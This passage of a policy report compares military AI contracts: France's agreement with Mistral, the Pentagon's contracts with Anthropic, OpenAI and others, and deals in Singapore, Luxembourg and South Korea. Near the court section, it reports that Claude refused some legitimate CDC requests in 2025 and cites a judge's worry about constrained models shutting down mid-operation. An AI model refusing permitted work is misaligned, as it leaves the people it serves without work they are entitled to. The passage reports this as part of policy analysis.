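### Whether the French agreement influenced Seoul

None of the Korean decisions described here cites the French agreement. The ministry's review took place four weeks before France notified Mistral of the contract and seven weeks before it became public. The civilian model project began even earlier. SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) marked six months of operation for a GPU cluster that serves the project, and A.X K1 appeared eleven days before the French announcement. The AX hubs, which the ministry promised for October 2026, were already on its list in November 2025.

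When Bae explained in July why South Korea needed its own AI, he talked about the United States and China. He said they were starting to control powerful AI like nuclear weapons, and that without its own capability South Korea would have no answer if a foreign service suddenly stopped or its price rose a hundredfold. France could in principle have influenced the later measures too. Officials might have followed the French research accord of March 2025, or read ZDNet Korea's article in January, before the ministry signed with SK Telecom in May.

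The form of the Korean measures also gives little sign of French influence. A ministry copying France would probably have chosen one national developer and let all its services order from it. Seoul has spread its work over several companies, and the one that signed the MoU lost the first big competition. French influence is therefore possible but not shown. ZDNet Korea used the French agreement to argue for a policy that the defence ministry was already pursuing.

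## Comparisons with American and other European military AI contracts

Korean writers discussed the French agreement as an example Seoul might follow. Commentators in Europe more often compared Mistral with the American AI companies, because seven weeks after the French announcement the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over who decides how the armed forces may use a model. The French agreement raises the same question, which public information does not answer.

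### What commentators compared

The Austrian outlet Trending Topics pointed out that Mistral also had military contracts but had met no comparable protest. The company would not say whether it excluded mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses in dispute in the United States. Neither Mistral nor the French ministry appears to have answered since. The question is practical because AMIAD's technical deputy director has listed a unit of autonomous robots among the partnership's uses.

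Mistral's silence is compatible with strict limits, loose limits or none, since suppliers often keep their terms confidential for commercial reasons. The lack of protest is also weak evidence, because OpenAI's critics had published contract wording to object to, whereas the terms of the French agreement are secret.

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) compares the American and European legal positions. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract. Constantin concludes that the American dispute could not happen in the same way in Europe, where a company would have no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to.

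The comparison is right about the AI Act, but the two situations have more in common than it suggests. Anthropic also relied on its contract, because no American regulation supported its limits. The American case was unusual in the punishment. A French ministry that disliked Mistral's terms could simply stop placing orders. Whether it could also bar the company on security grounds would depend on procurement law, not the AI Act.

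### The Pentagon's four suppliers

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported that the contracts run for two years and give the Pentagon access to the companies' staff as well as their technology, much as the French forces can call on Mistral's engineers.

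The four contracts have ceilings totaling $800 million, though the Pentagon may spend less. France has published no figure for its agreement, so the clearer difference is the number of suppliers. The Pentagon could try four companies' models side by side, while the French framework agreement covers only Mistral.

Anthropic's terms are the best documented because its lawsuit made them public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans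 and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits were written terms that no software enforced. Claude Gov includes software that scores requests for risk, but it cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an officer had used the model for a prohibited purpose, the company would probably not have known.

### Two limits and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead of imposing its own restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, the day after France announced its agreement with Mistral, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

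Anthropic's case was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not anticipate. If an agency could legally buy phone location records, a few analysts could use them to track a few people, but a model might let the agency track a whole city. An "all lawful uses" clause would allow this until legislators changed the law, whereas Anthropic's terms would forbid it immediately.

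Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know before the operation what it will and won't do. But a written exclusion agreed in advance provides that knowledge, which makes it easier to plan for than a model's unexpected refusal.

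The surveillance limit would also be of little use to a foreign buyer, because it protected Americans and the same policy allowed foreign intelligence work. A French or Korean ministry that wanted similar protection for its citizens would have to write it into its own contract.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

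The supply-chain designation lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its Anthropic contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

### What OpenAI agreed to

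OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its contracts. The company announced three "red lines", saying it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two closely resemble the limits over which Anthropic had lost its contracts.

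OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon may use its system "for all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic would not accept without exceptions. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it was confident that existing law, the contract, its safety software and the way it deploys the models would together rule out both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Much of the protection comes from how OpenAI deploys its models. It supplies them only through the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. A drone that has lost its connection therefore cannot rely on an OpenAI model to choose a target. A connected drone in principle could, so the remaining protection depends on the law and on classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI runs the safety software itself and can update the classifiers.

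Critics found the published terms vague. The Intercept (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within days by negotiating additions meant to prevent domestic spying. Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. The Intercept was unconvinced and said the company's changing messages raised further questions. Still, public criticism led to changes in the contract, which is unlikely to happen in France because the wording of its agreement is not public.

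OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and said it hoped Anthropic and other laboratories would consider the same deal.

### The dispute in court

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The court weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

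At a hearing in May, the government argued that the military could not rely on a company that might withdraw its service over its "ideological" views. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the administration was at the same time trying to work out how to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model to counter cyber threats.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the other case. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after deployment. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the sweeping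 penalties it had added.

The ruling did not end the exclusion, because the other designation remained. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld that designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin's summary, she held that the law concerns suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and she saw no such threat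 in a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but they applied different laws, so both results can stand for now. On the facts Lin described, Anthropic could not have switched Claude Gov off from outside. The majority's concern makes more sense for a model whose training leads it to refuse a request in the middle of an operation. A similar problem arose in civilian use in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to correct this. Testing before deployment would catch many such refusals, though probably not all.

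Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

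### What the American dispute means for France

The Pentagon moved away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace the company, even though it had several other approved suppliers. The French ministry would have to find another general supplier before it could replace Mistral, although it might be able to rely on its installed models in the meantime.

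The dispute also shows a drawback of the on-premises deployment that Mistral promised France. The supplier cannot see what officers type, so it has no way to check whether they respect its limits. Any limits in Mistral's terms would work much like Anthropic's did, as promises that the supplier can do little to verify. OpenAI can run such checks because it keeps the model in a cloud where its own software operates, but a customer that accepts this gives up some independence.

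The ministry would then be responsible for enforcement in France. It could record how its staff use the models and let someone outside the chain of command inspect the records, but no such arrangement is public.

Governments can also restrict what a supplier may do. According to Constantin, a US presidential memo in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. France could get much the same protection through a clause in its contract, particularly for updates. Such a clause would not settle whether an officer may use the model to select targets.

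### European cases

France's framework contract with Airbus is easier to assess than its agreement with Mistral because Airbus disclosed a €50 million ceiling. That is less than a third of what the Pentagon may pay each of its four AI suppliers.

The Airbus contract is narrower. The company will add AI to information systems that Airbus Defence and Space and Airbus Helicopters have delivered to the forces. It will begin with Spationav, France's maritime surveillance system, where AI is to merge satellite data automatically with the system's own data. An operator could then notice sooner, for example, that a satellite image shows a ship where Spationav has no record of one. Airbus also mentions possible uses in intelligence, cybersecurity and the management of military telecommunications networks.

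Outsiders can ask questions about the Airbus contract, such as whether Spationav now detects more ships or raises fewer false alarms. Airbus does not state a duration, required error rates or any limits on use. The contract also pays the original supplier to improve its own systems. This may be efficient, but it does little to reduce the dependence on a single builder that the DGA is now trying to address.

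Ukraine buys very differently. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes Brave1, a state initiative with an online marketplace from which military units can buy directly. Its catalogue has more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and AI surveillance systems. Suppliers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. The Ukrainian digital ministry has no plans to propose rules for AI in defence because it thinks they would slow innovation.

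Ukraine's Brave1 gets products to the front quickly because units choose the drones they need. France gives a central role to AMIAD, its defence ministry's AI agency, which is slower but applies more technical expertise before products reach soldiers. Because Ukraine is at war, it has good reason to accept risks that a peacetime ministry should not.

The table compares the four contracts. A dash marks a term that the accounts of the contract do not give.

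| | France and Mistral (December 2025) | Pentagon and four developers (July 2025) | Pentagon and OpenAI (2026) | France and Airbus (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's nationality | French | American | American | European |
| Number of suppliers | One | Four | One | One |
| Where the system runs | French infrastructure, according to Mistral | Partners' platforms for Claude Gov; – for the others | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safety software | Within systems that Airbus delivered |
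| Who sets limits on use | Undisclosed | Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov, until the Pentagon rejected it; – for the others | The law and the contract, with checks by OpenAI | – |
| Duration | Three years | Two years | – | – |
| Value | Undisclosed | Up to $200 million each | – | Up to €50 million |
| What is public | Supplier, users and term | Suppliers and ceilings; some of Anthropic's terms, through its lawsuit | Red lines and part of the contract | Ceiling, systems covered and first project |

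None of the four agreements is fully public. The Pentagon and Airbus disclose a maximum value, and OpenAI is the only supplier that has voluntarily published contract wording on use. Mistral's agreement is the only one with neither a public value nor any public statement about limits, unless the missing terms of the Airbus contract turn out to matter more than they seem to.

### What a buyer should require

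Goussac and Boulanin treat procurement as the stage when governments can turn general promises about responsible AI into obligations. France, Britain and the United States all have national principles for military AI, but a principle such as "reliability" has little effect on a supplier until a contract specifies how often the system may be wrong and who will check. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded the study, which draws on public documents, interviews and closed workshops.

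It recommends that, before inviting bids, buyers ask why they need the system at all and write requirements they can verify. Buyers should be able to test the supplier's claims independently. The contract should specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for particular risks and failures. Governments should also publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures.

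The Airbus contract defines the need most clearly because it names a system and a task. The Pentagon's awards refer only to broad national security challenges, and the Mistral announcement gave users a right of access without naming a task. The French ministry can define a need in each order, but these orders are not public.

France looks stronger on independent testing, thanks to AMIAD's engineers, but the agency has not published test results or required error rates for Mistral's models. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and Claude received high-level cloud security authorisations. These checks assess whether a company and its systems can protect information, not whether a model summarises a report accurately or identifies the right vehicle.

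Assigning responsibility for errors is the weakest point in all four cases. If a Mistral model drafted a naval mission plan and left out a minefield that appeared in one of its source documents, the ministry might blame the model, the staff officer who approved the plan or the engineers who fine-tuned the model on naval data. A good contract would at least separate the supplier's faults from the user's, but none of the published terms do.

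Hegseth's January instruction told suppliers clearly what the Pentagon expected of them, which is part of what Goussac and Boulanin recommend. But it concerned the Pentagon's freedom to use a model, whereas they want governments to specify how well a model must perform and how a supplier should prove it. A contract could contain both, so the Pentagon could insist on all lawful uses and still refuse to deploy a model in a weapon until it had passed a demanding test.

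Products that keep changing need repeated testing. Representatives of the American companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months to develop. Goussac and Boulanin note that the usual way of testing military equipment assumes a finished product that meets fixed requirements, and that buying AI as a continually updated service undermines this assumption. The French ministry would therefore need a contractual right to keep an old version of a Mistral model if the new one does worse in its tests.

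The study covers AI for planning and conducting military operations and excludes logistics, personnel and other support work. Its scope would include using Mistral's models to plan naval missions, but not many of their early uses, such as drafting procurement contracts. A single framework agreement that covers both kinds of use would need stricter conditions for some orders than for others.

These comparisons cover only what outsiders can verify. The French contract may contain detailed but undisclosed tests, exclusions and liability rules, and Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how governments apply their commitments when they speed up procurement. Commercial secrecy and security justify withholding some of this information, but they are a weaker reason for withholding whether a supplier's terms exclude autonomous weapons, since OpenAI has published its position on that while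 working for the Pentagon.

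## Foreign governments that chose to work with France and Mistral

A few governments have gone to Mistral for help with military AI. Luxembourg gets Mistral's products, which run on machines inside the country, and Singapore got help training its own model. In South Korea, the electronics company Samsung has bought a stake in Mistral, but the army is not known to have bought anything from Mistral.

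Singapore and Luxembourg both made their arrangements in 2025, before the French ministry had a framework agreement, so the news of that agreement in January 2026 could not have drawn them to Mistral.

### Singapore: help in training a model

In March 2025, Singapore's defence ministry, its Defence Science and Technology Agency and DSO National Laboratories agreed to work with Mistral, DefenseMirror reported in *Singapore's Defence Ministry Partners with France's Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025). The report appeared 16 days after AMIAD and Mistral signed their research accord. The partners planned to adapt Mistral's existing language models and build a new one to help commanders plan missions and interpret large amounts of data. One attraction was that Mistral's models can run on networks cut off from the internet.

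DSO is Singapore's largest defence research organisation, with more than 1,800 engineers and scientists. It had trained language models for years but lacked experience with a design called mixture of experts.

An ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every word or piece of a word. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into separate blocks, called "experts", and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. If a layer has eight experts and the router picks two, the other six are not used for that piece. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses at any one time. SK Telecom's A.X K1 also works this way. The name "experts" is a little misleading, since none is assigned a subject such as logistics or Malay. The router learns its choices during training, and they seldom match subjects a person would recognise.

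Training such a model is harder than running it. If the router sends too many inputs to a few experts early on, those experts improve faster and receive even more, and much of the model ends up contributing little. Developers can prevent this, but they learn much of how to do so by training at full scale. Chieu Hai Leong, who leads DSO's language-model research, says in Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI*, an undated account on the company's website, that published research "often lags behind what actually works in practice." The two teams worked in a shared development environment, used Mistral's own training software, and took some of the language data from the national programme AI Singapore.

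According to Mistral, the finished model led its class on tests of Southeast Asian languages and was good enough for DSO's operational uses. These are the supplier's own claims, and they don't include scores, the model's size or the names of the models it beat. Tests of Malay or Thai also show little about how well the model would handle mission planning. The price Singapore paid and the owner of the trained parameters are not public. Ownership would determine whether DSO could give the model to another company for further work.

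Still, Singapore seems to have gained engineers who have built such a model themselves, which most buyers of AI do not get. DSO used an outside vendor to pursue its goal of AI that does not depend on any vendor, an approach close to Rondepierre's view of sovereignty. Chieu's reasons for choosing Mistral were technical. The company had already run mixture-of-experts models in real products, and Chieu does not mention its nationality or any wish to avoid American suppliers.

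DSO and Mistral have since begun a second phase, working on small reasoning models that can run on autonomous systems in the field. This moves the partnership from headquarters software towards the kind of machine France is developing in Pendragon. DSO may have returned to Mistral because the first project went well, or because independence requires more than one model.

### Luxembourg: finished products on local machines

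Luxembourg's government signed a strategic partnership with Mistral on 17 June 2025. The signatories included the prime minister and the ministers for defence, the economy, digitalisation and research. According to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025), most of the partnership is civilian. The state will use Mistral's services to improve public administration, and public research institutes will work with the company on AI whose decisions people can explain and trust. Mistral will also open an office in the country.

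The defence minister also signed a separate contract with Mistral to bring AI tools into the work of the Luxembourg armed forces. The contract came six months before France notified Mistral of the framework agreement. At least one NATO army had therefore signed with Mistral before the French ministry's endorsement, which the Ukrainian outlet razomua.media predicted would help the company with other NATO armies. The research accord of March 2025 may have helped Mistral win the Luxembourg contract, though Luxembourg's announcement does not mention it.

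Luxembourg's government calls data sovereignty the common thread of its partnership with Mistral, even though Mistral is a foreign supplier. It explains that all the solutions are hosted on site so that sensitive data stays "under the exclusive control of the State". Sovereignty in this sense depends on where the machines are and who runs them. A country of fewer than 700,000 people could hardly ask for more, since training its own large model would cost far too much for the use it would get. The arrangement's weakness is that Luxembourg relies on a company in Paris for later versions.

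The announcement does not include a price, the number of military users, a list of tasks or any limits on use. Outsiders know about as little about this contract as they do about the French one.

### South Korea's ties with Mistral

South Korea's contacts with Mistral and with the French government multiplied in 2026. None of the main contacts was about both defence and AI, although Korean reports often put the two in the same headline.

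| Contact in 2026 | What the Korean side obtains | Involves Mistral | Concerns defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Mistral's chief executive meets presidential AI officials | Talks on cooperation | Yes | No |
| July: Naver Cloud partnership | Mistral's models and engineers for Korean customers | Yes | No |
| September: Samsung's investment | A share in the company and an exclusive model | Yes | No |
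| September: amended pact on military secrets | Tighter rules for exchanging classified information | No | Yes |
| September: memorandums on AI, chips and quantum technology | Joint research and business projects | No | No |

Some of South Korea's cooperation with France and Mistral began before the French military deal. Samsung's venture-capital arm invested in Mistral in 2024, and the French and South Korean governments agreed on an "AI strategy package" at a summit in November 2025. When Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, came to Seoul with President Macron in April 2026, he asked to meet the officials in charge of carrying out the package. Digital Today names two of them, Lim Moon-young, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, and Ha Jung-woo, then the president's AI secretary. The two sides agreed that sovereign AI was central to competitiveness, and neither is reported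 to have raised defence. Lim said Mistral's emphasis on efficiency and openness fitted South Korea's strategy completely, but he also stressed that South Korea was building its own foundation model.

The July agreement with Naver Cloud gives Korean customers Mistral's latest models on Naver's cloud and sends Mistral's engineers to their sites. The partners first aim to bring Mistral's manufacturing tools into Korean factories, for example to spot faulty products as they appear on the line. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, Mistral AI sign partnership to target manufacturing AI* describes the partnership as an alternative to American AI, but notes that both companies belong to a coalition working on the American company Nvidia's Nemotron models. Naver Cloud is also seeking military customers for its own models, and the article does not suggest it will offer them Mistral's.

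### Samsung's share in the company

Samsung's semiconductor division led the €3 billion funding round that Mistral announced on 8 September. Jang Yoo-mi of ZDNet Korea looked at the division's motives the same day in *ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상* (장, 2026).

Chip factories produce large amounts of confidential data, such as process recipes, equipment logs and the share of chips that work. Samsung therefore wanted models it could run and adapt on its own machines, which Mistral's open weights allow. Mistral will also build a model exclusively for Samsung, intended to protect its semiconductor information, according to The Korea Times' *Lee's trip to France builds fresh momentum to deepen 140-year-old relationship* (2026). Samsung may also gain a customer, because Mistral needs memory chips for its data centres, but no supply contract is confirmed.

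Jang thinks Samsung chose Mistral over a Korean developer partly because Samsung and Mistral hardly compete. Samsung had tried to develop an AI chip called Mach with Naver, but the two stopped working together in 2024, reportedly after disagreeing over how competitive the chip was and who they could sell it to. If so, Samsung's choice reflects business history at least as much as the quality of Korean models.

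Samsung's investment gives it a relationship with Mistral but not control. Samsung had not disclosed its contribution when the round was announced, but reports in July had put it at up to €1 billion, which would buy a little under 5% of a company worth €21 billion. The shares also belong to Samsung, so they give the South Korean state no claim on Mistral's models. Mistral, the French armed forces' domestic supplier, now has a Dutch and a South Korean company as strategic investors. This makes it less fully domestic than it was, although their stakes are too small to threaten French control.

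### The state visit

Mistral announced the investment on the day President Lee Jae Myung met Macron in Paris. Jang notes that neither Samsung nor either government has attributed the deal to diplomacy, and Mensch had already discussed chips with Samsung's managers in April.

The two countries signed 16 documents before and during the visit, ranging from agreements between governments to deals between companies. Only some are memorandums, although the Korean news agency News1 called them "16 MOUs" in *한-프랑스 'MOU 16건' 군사안보·AI·원전 밀착* (심, 한 and 김, 2026).

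The clearest defence document amends the existing agreement on protecting military secrets. Shim and colleagues report that the amendment adds France's secretariat-general for defence and national security to the responsible authorities and sets new limits on who may see the material. The presidents had not signed a military logistics agreement, but they agreed to seek one soon. It would let each country's forces receive goods and services from the other and settle the bill afterwards. The Korea Times' *Korea, France expand cooperation on military info, logistics, defense industry* (2026) also reports a general intention to combine French technology with Korean manufacturing in the defence industry, and mentions Airbus, but neither this nor the two agreements concern AI.

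The amended secrets agreement could matter to military AI later, because the two armies would need rules for handling each other's classified data if they ever wanted to test a model on it. There is no sign that they plan such tests.

Although the presidents were described as having "deepened cooperation in defence and AI", the AI documents are civilian. South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum on AI, chips and quantum technology that builds on a letter of intent from April. It provides for regular meetings, joint research, projects between innovative companies and help in attracting investment, according to iNews24. The ministry's other results from the trip include a university exchange and a project that uses AI to develop crops for a changing climate.

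### Whether these ties undercut the call for domestic models

These deals can be read as contradicting South Korea's calls for domestic models. Samsung, the country's largest company, has chosen Mistral for some of its most valuable secrets, and a leading seller of "sovereign AI" distributes Mistral's models. If Mistral is safe enough for Samsung's chip recipes, it is hard to see why it would be too dangerous for an army's maintenance records. Korean developers could also have used Samsung's investment and factory data to improve their own models.

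On the other reading, the ties and the call for domestic models concern different things, because the Korean argument is about the armed forces and none of the contacts with Mistral gives them a model. A company that chooses the wrong model loses money and can change supplier, but an army may not discover its mistake until it is at war. Working with Mistral could also strengthen Korean expertise. An unnamed industry source told Jang that Samsung probably wants to improve its own engineers' skills and bring the technology in-house, much as DSO did in Singapore. After the American cut-off in June, Ha argued for both national capabilities and international cooperation.

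The second reading fits the facts better, because Seoul has not slowed its own model programme or proposed a French substitute. But Samsung's decision weakens the broader claim that only a Korean model can be trusted with Korean secrets, because it suggests that a demanding customer can accept a foreign developer if the customer controls the machines and the data. The case for domestic military models then has to rest on later versions, security-cleared staff and wartime support, where a Korean supplier has a real but smaller advantage.

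Singapore's approach is another option, though it hardly comes up in the Korean debate. The Korean defence ministry could pay a foreign developer to help a state institute train a model, then keep the model and learn from the work. South Korea needs this less than Singapore does, since several Korean companies already train large models, but it might make sense for a specific gap, such as small models for drones.

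### Arcadia and the fear of a French dependency

France is also looking for partners for its own military AI, and has met the same objection that Koreans raise against the United States. The dispute is over Arcadia, the command software in which Mistral takes part. Arcadia combines data from sources such as satellites, radars, drones and soldiers into one picture for commanders. France presents it as an alternative to Maven, the American system that NATO bought from Palantir in 2025. Rommen (2026) reported for Euronews that France would begin testing Arcadia at a NATO exercise in June 2026.

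In July, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. Arcadia was to be the starting point, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. By September the agreement looked weaker. According to internal German notes seen by Politico and summarised by Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*, German officials feared exchanging dependence on an American company for dependence on a French one, and did not want work on Arcadia to interfere with a German platform. They accepted that any system Germany builds would have to exchange information with the French one.

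Germany's caution about relying on France follows the same reasoning as the case for a Korean model. Germany hesitated even though it has more reason than most countries to trust France. Its caution is also partly commercial, because it has its own industry to protect.

Stanciuc notes that by then the European Union had also refused to fund Arcadia as a "project of common interest". In October, La Lettre attributed the refusal to the project being too French. La Lettre's *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards* (2026) puts the programme's cost in the billions of euros and reports that the forces want to open it to more competition. Thales is campaigning loudly for the contracts, but faces competition from ChapsVision, a French company, and Systematic, a Danish one. A large role for Systematic could change the EU's decision by making Arcadia harder to dismiss as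 purely French.

Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, that European defence ministries are trying to limit their reliance on Palantir. There is certainly demand for alternatives to American suppliers, but that does not settle whose product the ministries will buy.

### The centre in Rennes

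France has had more success with foreign governments through an institution than through a product. It plans to open the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) in Rennes in 2027. Allied countries would work there on developing and evaluating military AI and on making their systems work together, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026). Partners would gain shared experience and perhaps common tests. No report mentions a role for Mistral or a promise that partners would receive a model.

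France first wanted a NATO centre of excellence, a specialised body run by member states and accredited by the alliance. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported that in October France had the support of Britain, Germany and Italy despite early American resistance. The French version, *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026), predicted NATO's approval by Christmas. But NATO was already cutting back its centres, and by mid-November it had suspended new ones while it reviewed its policy. France decided to go ahead on its own and seek NATO recognition later.

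The official launch was set for 20 November, according to *La France lance un centre international de l'IA de défense à Rennes* (Boero, 2026). On 24 November, The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) named the first partners. Britain is not among the four countries in the headline, though this need not mean that it has withdrawn its support. Germany's choice to join is consistent with its doubts about Arcadia, because it can help set common standards in Rennes and still build its own software.

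ZDNet Korea covered the plan on 13 November, before any partner was confirmed. Kim Dong-won's article, which drew on Reuters and Euronews, covers both self-reliance and work with allies, and the two are in tension. Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partners* (2026) mentions the partners in its headline, while Kim's headline is about France setting out for self-reliance in defence AI. Kim opens by describing the centre as a way to reduce dependence on American companies. Kim later describes the ministry's aim as less dependence on foreign technology in general, and ends with Rondepierre, who wants to speed up the adoption of military AI together with allies.

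The article describes the plan accurately and reports the NATO suspension clearly, but its emphasis makes a cooperative project look like a national one. Kim compares the Rennes centre with South Korea's defence AX hub in Pangyo, which serves one country's army and industry, while the Rennes centre is supposed to bring several armies together. A closer Korean equivalent would be a seat at Rennes. The idea is not far-fetched, since South Korea joined NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn in 2022 without belonging to the alliance, but no report mentions an invitation.
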